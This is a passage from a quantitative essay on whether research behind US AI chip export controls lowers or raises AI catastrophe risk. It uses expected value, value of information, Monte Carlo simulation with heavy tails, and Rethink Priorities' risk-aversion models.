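The controls are expected to cut the risk by 6.5 basis points, so a government that wants to minimise the risk should adopt them. If it could learn the true outcome beforehand, it would still adopt them when they help, but it would drop them in the quarter of cases where they add 40 basis points. The expected cut would then rise to 16.5 basis points. Knowing beforehand whether the controls raise or lower the risk is therefore worth 10 basis points, more than the 6.5 expected from adopting them without that knowledge.

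No study could be that reliable. Suppose a study finds either that the controls help or that they harm, and is right with probability *a* whichever is true. A government that acts on the finding gets an expected cut of 16.5*a* − 10(1 − *a*).

| Chance the study is right | Expected cut if the government follows it | Gain over adopting the controls anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.9 | None, so the government should ignore it |
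| 70% | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 16.5 | 10 |

A study has to be right at least 62 per cent of the time to be worth anything, because a government should not abandon a policy whose expected effect is positive on weaker evidence. Information is worth most when the choice between keeping and abandoning the policy is closest. If the chance of harm were 34 per cent, knowing whether the policy helps or harms would be worth nearly 14 basis points.

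This suggests spending the same grant on finding out whether the controls raise or lower AI risk. If officials acted on a reliable finding only a fifth of the time, it would still be worth 2 basis points, compared with 1.3 for research that only helped bring the controls about. But researchers probably couldn't have produced such a finding in 2020, because they would have had to know how American companies would use a lead and how Beijing would respond, and they still know little about either. The finding is also worth less as time passes. If half of the controls' effect still lies ahead, learning the sign now is worth at most 5 basis points, and less if lifting the controls can't undo the harm.

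### Running the model as a simulation

In reality the controls could have any effect, not just one of three. Monte Carlo simulation handles this by drawing random values for every input, calculating the result and repeating the process many times. For the chip research, one run goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.55 the controls help, from 0.55 to 0.75 they have no effect, and above 0.75 they harm.
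2. Draw the size of the effect from a lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly small but a few are very large. Set its mean to 30 if the controls help and 40 if they harm.
3. Draw the causal share from a distribution between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8 has a mean of 0.2 and puts 90 per cent of its values between 0.04 and 0.43.
4. Multiply the size by the share, and make the result negative if the controls harm.

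The average over all the runs estimates the value of the research. This average should be close to the earlier figure of 1.3, as long as the share doesn't depend on the outcome. The simulation also shows the spread of results, and the research does harm in about a quarter of runs. The share can be linked to the outcome by drawing it in step 3 from a distribution with a higher mean whenever step 1 gives harm.

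### Heavy tails on both sides

The simulated average settles more slowly when the tails are heavier, meaning that more of the total comes from rare, extreme results. In a lognormal distribution, the heaviness of the tails depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the size. The table varies only σ, keeping the mean benefit at 30 and the mean harm at 40. The last two columns give the standard error, the typical gap between the simulated average and the policy's true mean of 6.5.

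| σ | Median benefit | Part of the mean benefit from the top 1% of cases | Standard error, 1,000 runs | Standard error, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 37% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 75% | 85 | 8.5 |

With σ at 2, two people could each run the model 1,000 times with identical inputs and get averages of opposite sign. With σ at 3, even 100,000 runs may not be enough to settle the sign. Positive and negative extremes don't reliably cancel, because they are so rare that a simulation may include several of one kind and none of the other.

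More runs solve that problem but not the problem of choosing the tails. Suppose σ stays at 1 for the benefits but rises from 1 to 1.5 for the harms, with the median harm still at 24 basis points. The worst 5 per cent of harmful cases then start at 286 basis points instead of 126. The mean harm rises from 40 to 75, and the policy's overall mean falls from +6.5 to −2.2, even though the controls are still more than twice as likely to help as to harm and the typical harm hasn't changed. Hardly anyone has evidence that could distinguish the two harm distributions.

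*Counterproductive Altruism* argues for a heavy tail of harm, which is a reason to take the second distribution seriously. If a model gives the controls a long tail of benefits (for example, a slowdown that saves the world) but caps the harm at a moderate level, much of its result comes from that assumption.

A probability must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so if the risk without the controls is 20 per cent, the controls can remove at most 2,000 basis points but could in principle add 8,000. Replacing every impossible draw with the nearest limit lowers the policy's mean from 6.5 to 5.6 when σ is 2 for both benefits and harms, and to 2.5 when σ is 3. The limits remove more benefit than harm because a risk of 20 per cent has less room to fall than to rise.

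### How Rethink Priorities models harm

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, published a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that includes the chance that a project does harm. The model estimates the value of projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. Users supply a range for each input, and the model draws 150,000 samples.

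In each run, Rethink Priorities' model randomly draws whether the project works, fails or backfires. A simpler model might multiply the project's value by its chance of success. If that chance is 70 per cent and failure achieves nothing, both methods give the same mean. But multiplying gives every run 70 per cent of the benefit, so only the random draw shows how likely a project is to achieve nothing or cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. For AI projects, the default settings include what Rethink Priorities calls a nontrivial chance of backfiring.

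When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the estimated value of such projects swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and settled only after billions of runs. Most of that instability comes from the number of people who might live if humanity spread through space. An estimate in basis points avoids this problem because it measures only the change in risk, not how bad a catastrophe would be.

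The model also draws each input independently, which Rethink Priorities regards as a serious weakness. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands fastest, their expected value could become massively negative. The estimate for the chip research has the same problem on a smaller scale if the research accounts for a larger share of the controls' effect in scenarios where they do harm.

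The part of the model for valuing research covers only projects that aim to improve work on global health or animal welfare. If such a project finds no improvement, or nobody adopts the one it finds, the loss is the money spent. Research on chip controls can also lead people to adopt something harmful, so it fits better in the part of the model for direct projects.

### Funders who mind doing harm

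A funder may dislike causing harm more than it values doing an equal amount of good. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, tests how this changes the ranking of projects. It compares a risky and a conservative project, both meant to reduce existential risk. The risky project has the higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire than the conservative one.

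The risky project is about ten times as good as the conservative one for a funder who cares only about expected value and assumes the effects last 10,000 years or more. For a funder who is strongly averse to unknown probabilities, the risky project is much worse than doing nothing, while the conservative one is still highly valuable. But if the funder is instead averse to spending money that makes no difference or does harm, even a moderate aversion makes both projects worse than doing nothing. The chip research resembles the risky project because the main uncertainty is whether its effect is good or bad.

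One of the methods ranks the outcomes from worst to best and gives extra weight to the worst. Applied to the controls, it starts from the worst case, a loss of 40 basis points. It then adds 40 for the 75 per cent chance of doing at least as well as no effect, and another 30 for the 55 per cent chance that the controls help:

−40 + 40 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.55 = 6.5

A cautious funder shrinks the two probabilities before multiplying, commonly by raising them to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, they become 0.65 and 0.41, and the total falls to about −1.8.

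Rethink Priorities measures caution by asking people to choose between saving 10 people for certain and gambling on saving 1,000. A funder who maximises expected value takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If this caution is modelled using powers, the controls become a bad bet for anyone who would insist on a chance of success above about 3.6 per cent. That is only mild caution, as many people would want much better odds before letting ten people die.

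A successor model supports a fund that Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May 2026 to divide donations between causes. The model combines 14 moral worldviews, some of them risk-averse. In the comments on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, staff explained that a highly risk-averse donor who gives even 1 per cent weight to the far future might avoid some funds that work on catastrophic risks, because those funds could make extinction more likely.

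The staff also admitted that one of their inputs, a 40 per cent discount for the chance that AI makes other charitable work pointless, came from informally asking several people. But raising it to 90 per cent changed the division of money between causes only a little, so that division did not depend much on getting the discount right.

### How long the controls last

The effects of 30 and 40 basis points assume that the controls remain in force for eight years, until October 2030. American policy has changed almost every year since 2022, so a better model would include the chance that a government abandons them. If it does so with probability *q* at the end of each year, the expected time in force is

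(1 − (1 − *q*)^8) ÷ *q* years

If benefits and harms both build up steadily and stop when the controls end, ending the controls sooner reduces both in the same proportion and doesn't change the sign of the net value. But the harms may last longer than the benefits. China's chip shortage starts to ease as soon as Nvidia can sell freely again, while a Chinese chip industry, or a belief in Beijing that AI decides national power, would outlast the controls. In the most extreme case, all the harm comes at the start and only the benefit depends on how long the controls last.

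| Chance of repeal each year | Expected years in force | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 16.5 | 10 | +6.5 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 11.7 | 10 | +1.7 |
| 15% | 4.9 | 10.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 8.6 | 10 | −1.4 |

On these figures, the controls have to last almost five years to make up for the harm they do at the start. Adopting them and then abandoning them may be worse than either keeping them or never starting. The tool controls are a partial exception, because factories that went without machines for years would remain behind for some time after sales resumed.

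The duration term applies only to the policy. The causal share estimates already account for the chance that officials would have adopted the same rule 22 months later, so shortening the research's effect for that reason would count the delay twice.

Duration can also mean how long the good effects of avoiding a catastrophe last. Rethink Priorities tries periods of 100 to 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years, each ending when some other event undoes the benefit. A longer period makes a cut in risk more valuable and an increase more harmful, but it doesn't change which is more likely.

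### A supporter, a critic and an agnostic

People who disagree about the research can use the same model with different inputs. In the table, the benefit depends on how long the controls last, and all the harm comes at the start.

| Input | Supporter | Agnostic | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the controls help | 70% | 35–65% | 25% |
| Chance that they have no effect | 20% | 20% | 20% |
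| Chance that they harm | 10% | 15–45% | 55% |
| Cut in risk if they help (basis points) | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Added risk if they harm (basis points) | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Part of the benefit that arrives before repeal | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Causal share if they help | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Causal share if they harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Value of the controls | +23.2 | −6.2 to +9.2 | −19.5 |
| Value of the research | +4.6 | −1.2 to +1.8 | −6.4 |

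The supporter's inputs are meant to fit someone like Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the first CSET grant for Open Philanthropy. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he listed the controls on chips and chipmaking tools among achievements that are arguably "concrete progress on worst-case AI risks". He gave no probabilities, so the figures are not his. He also credited such progress to dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years, which is a reason not to give CSET too large a share of the credit.

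The critic thinks the research both shaped the rules and spread the idea of an AI race, and so gives it a larger share of the harm.

The supporter's and the critic's estimates of the research's value differ by 11 basis points. To see which inputs matter most, suppose they both use the agnostic's figures for one kind of input at a time and keep their own for everything else.

| What they agree on | Supporter | Critic | Gap |
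|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.6 | −6.4 | 11.0 |
| Chances (50% help, 20% no effect, 30% harm) | +2.4 | −3.1 | 5.5 |
| Sizes of benefit and harm | +3.2 | −4.6 | 7.8 |
| Causal shares | +4.6 | −3.9 | 8.5 |
| How long the benefit lasts | +3.5 | −6.3 | 9.8 |

Agreeing on the chances of help and harm would halve the gap between the supporter and the critic, more than agreeing on any other input would. This is partly because the critic's estimate of the chance of harm is more than five times the supporter's, while their estimates of how large the help and harm would be differ only by a factor of two. But nobody has measured those sizes either, and they might matter most if people disagreed about them by a factor of ten.

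The supporter and the critic could agree on the chance of harm and still disagree about whether the research has positive or negative value. The supporter would approve of the research if the chance of harm were below about 51 per cent, the agnostic if it were below about 33 per cent, and the critic if it were below about 6 per cent. The critic's threshold is so low because the critic's other inputs make harm from the research 12 times as large as any benefit. Evidence that convinced everyone that the chance of harm was 30 per cent would therefore change neither the supporter's verdict nor the critic's.
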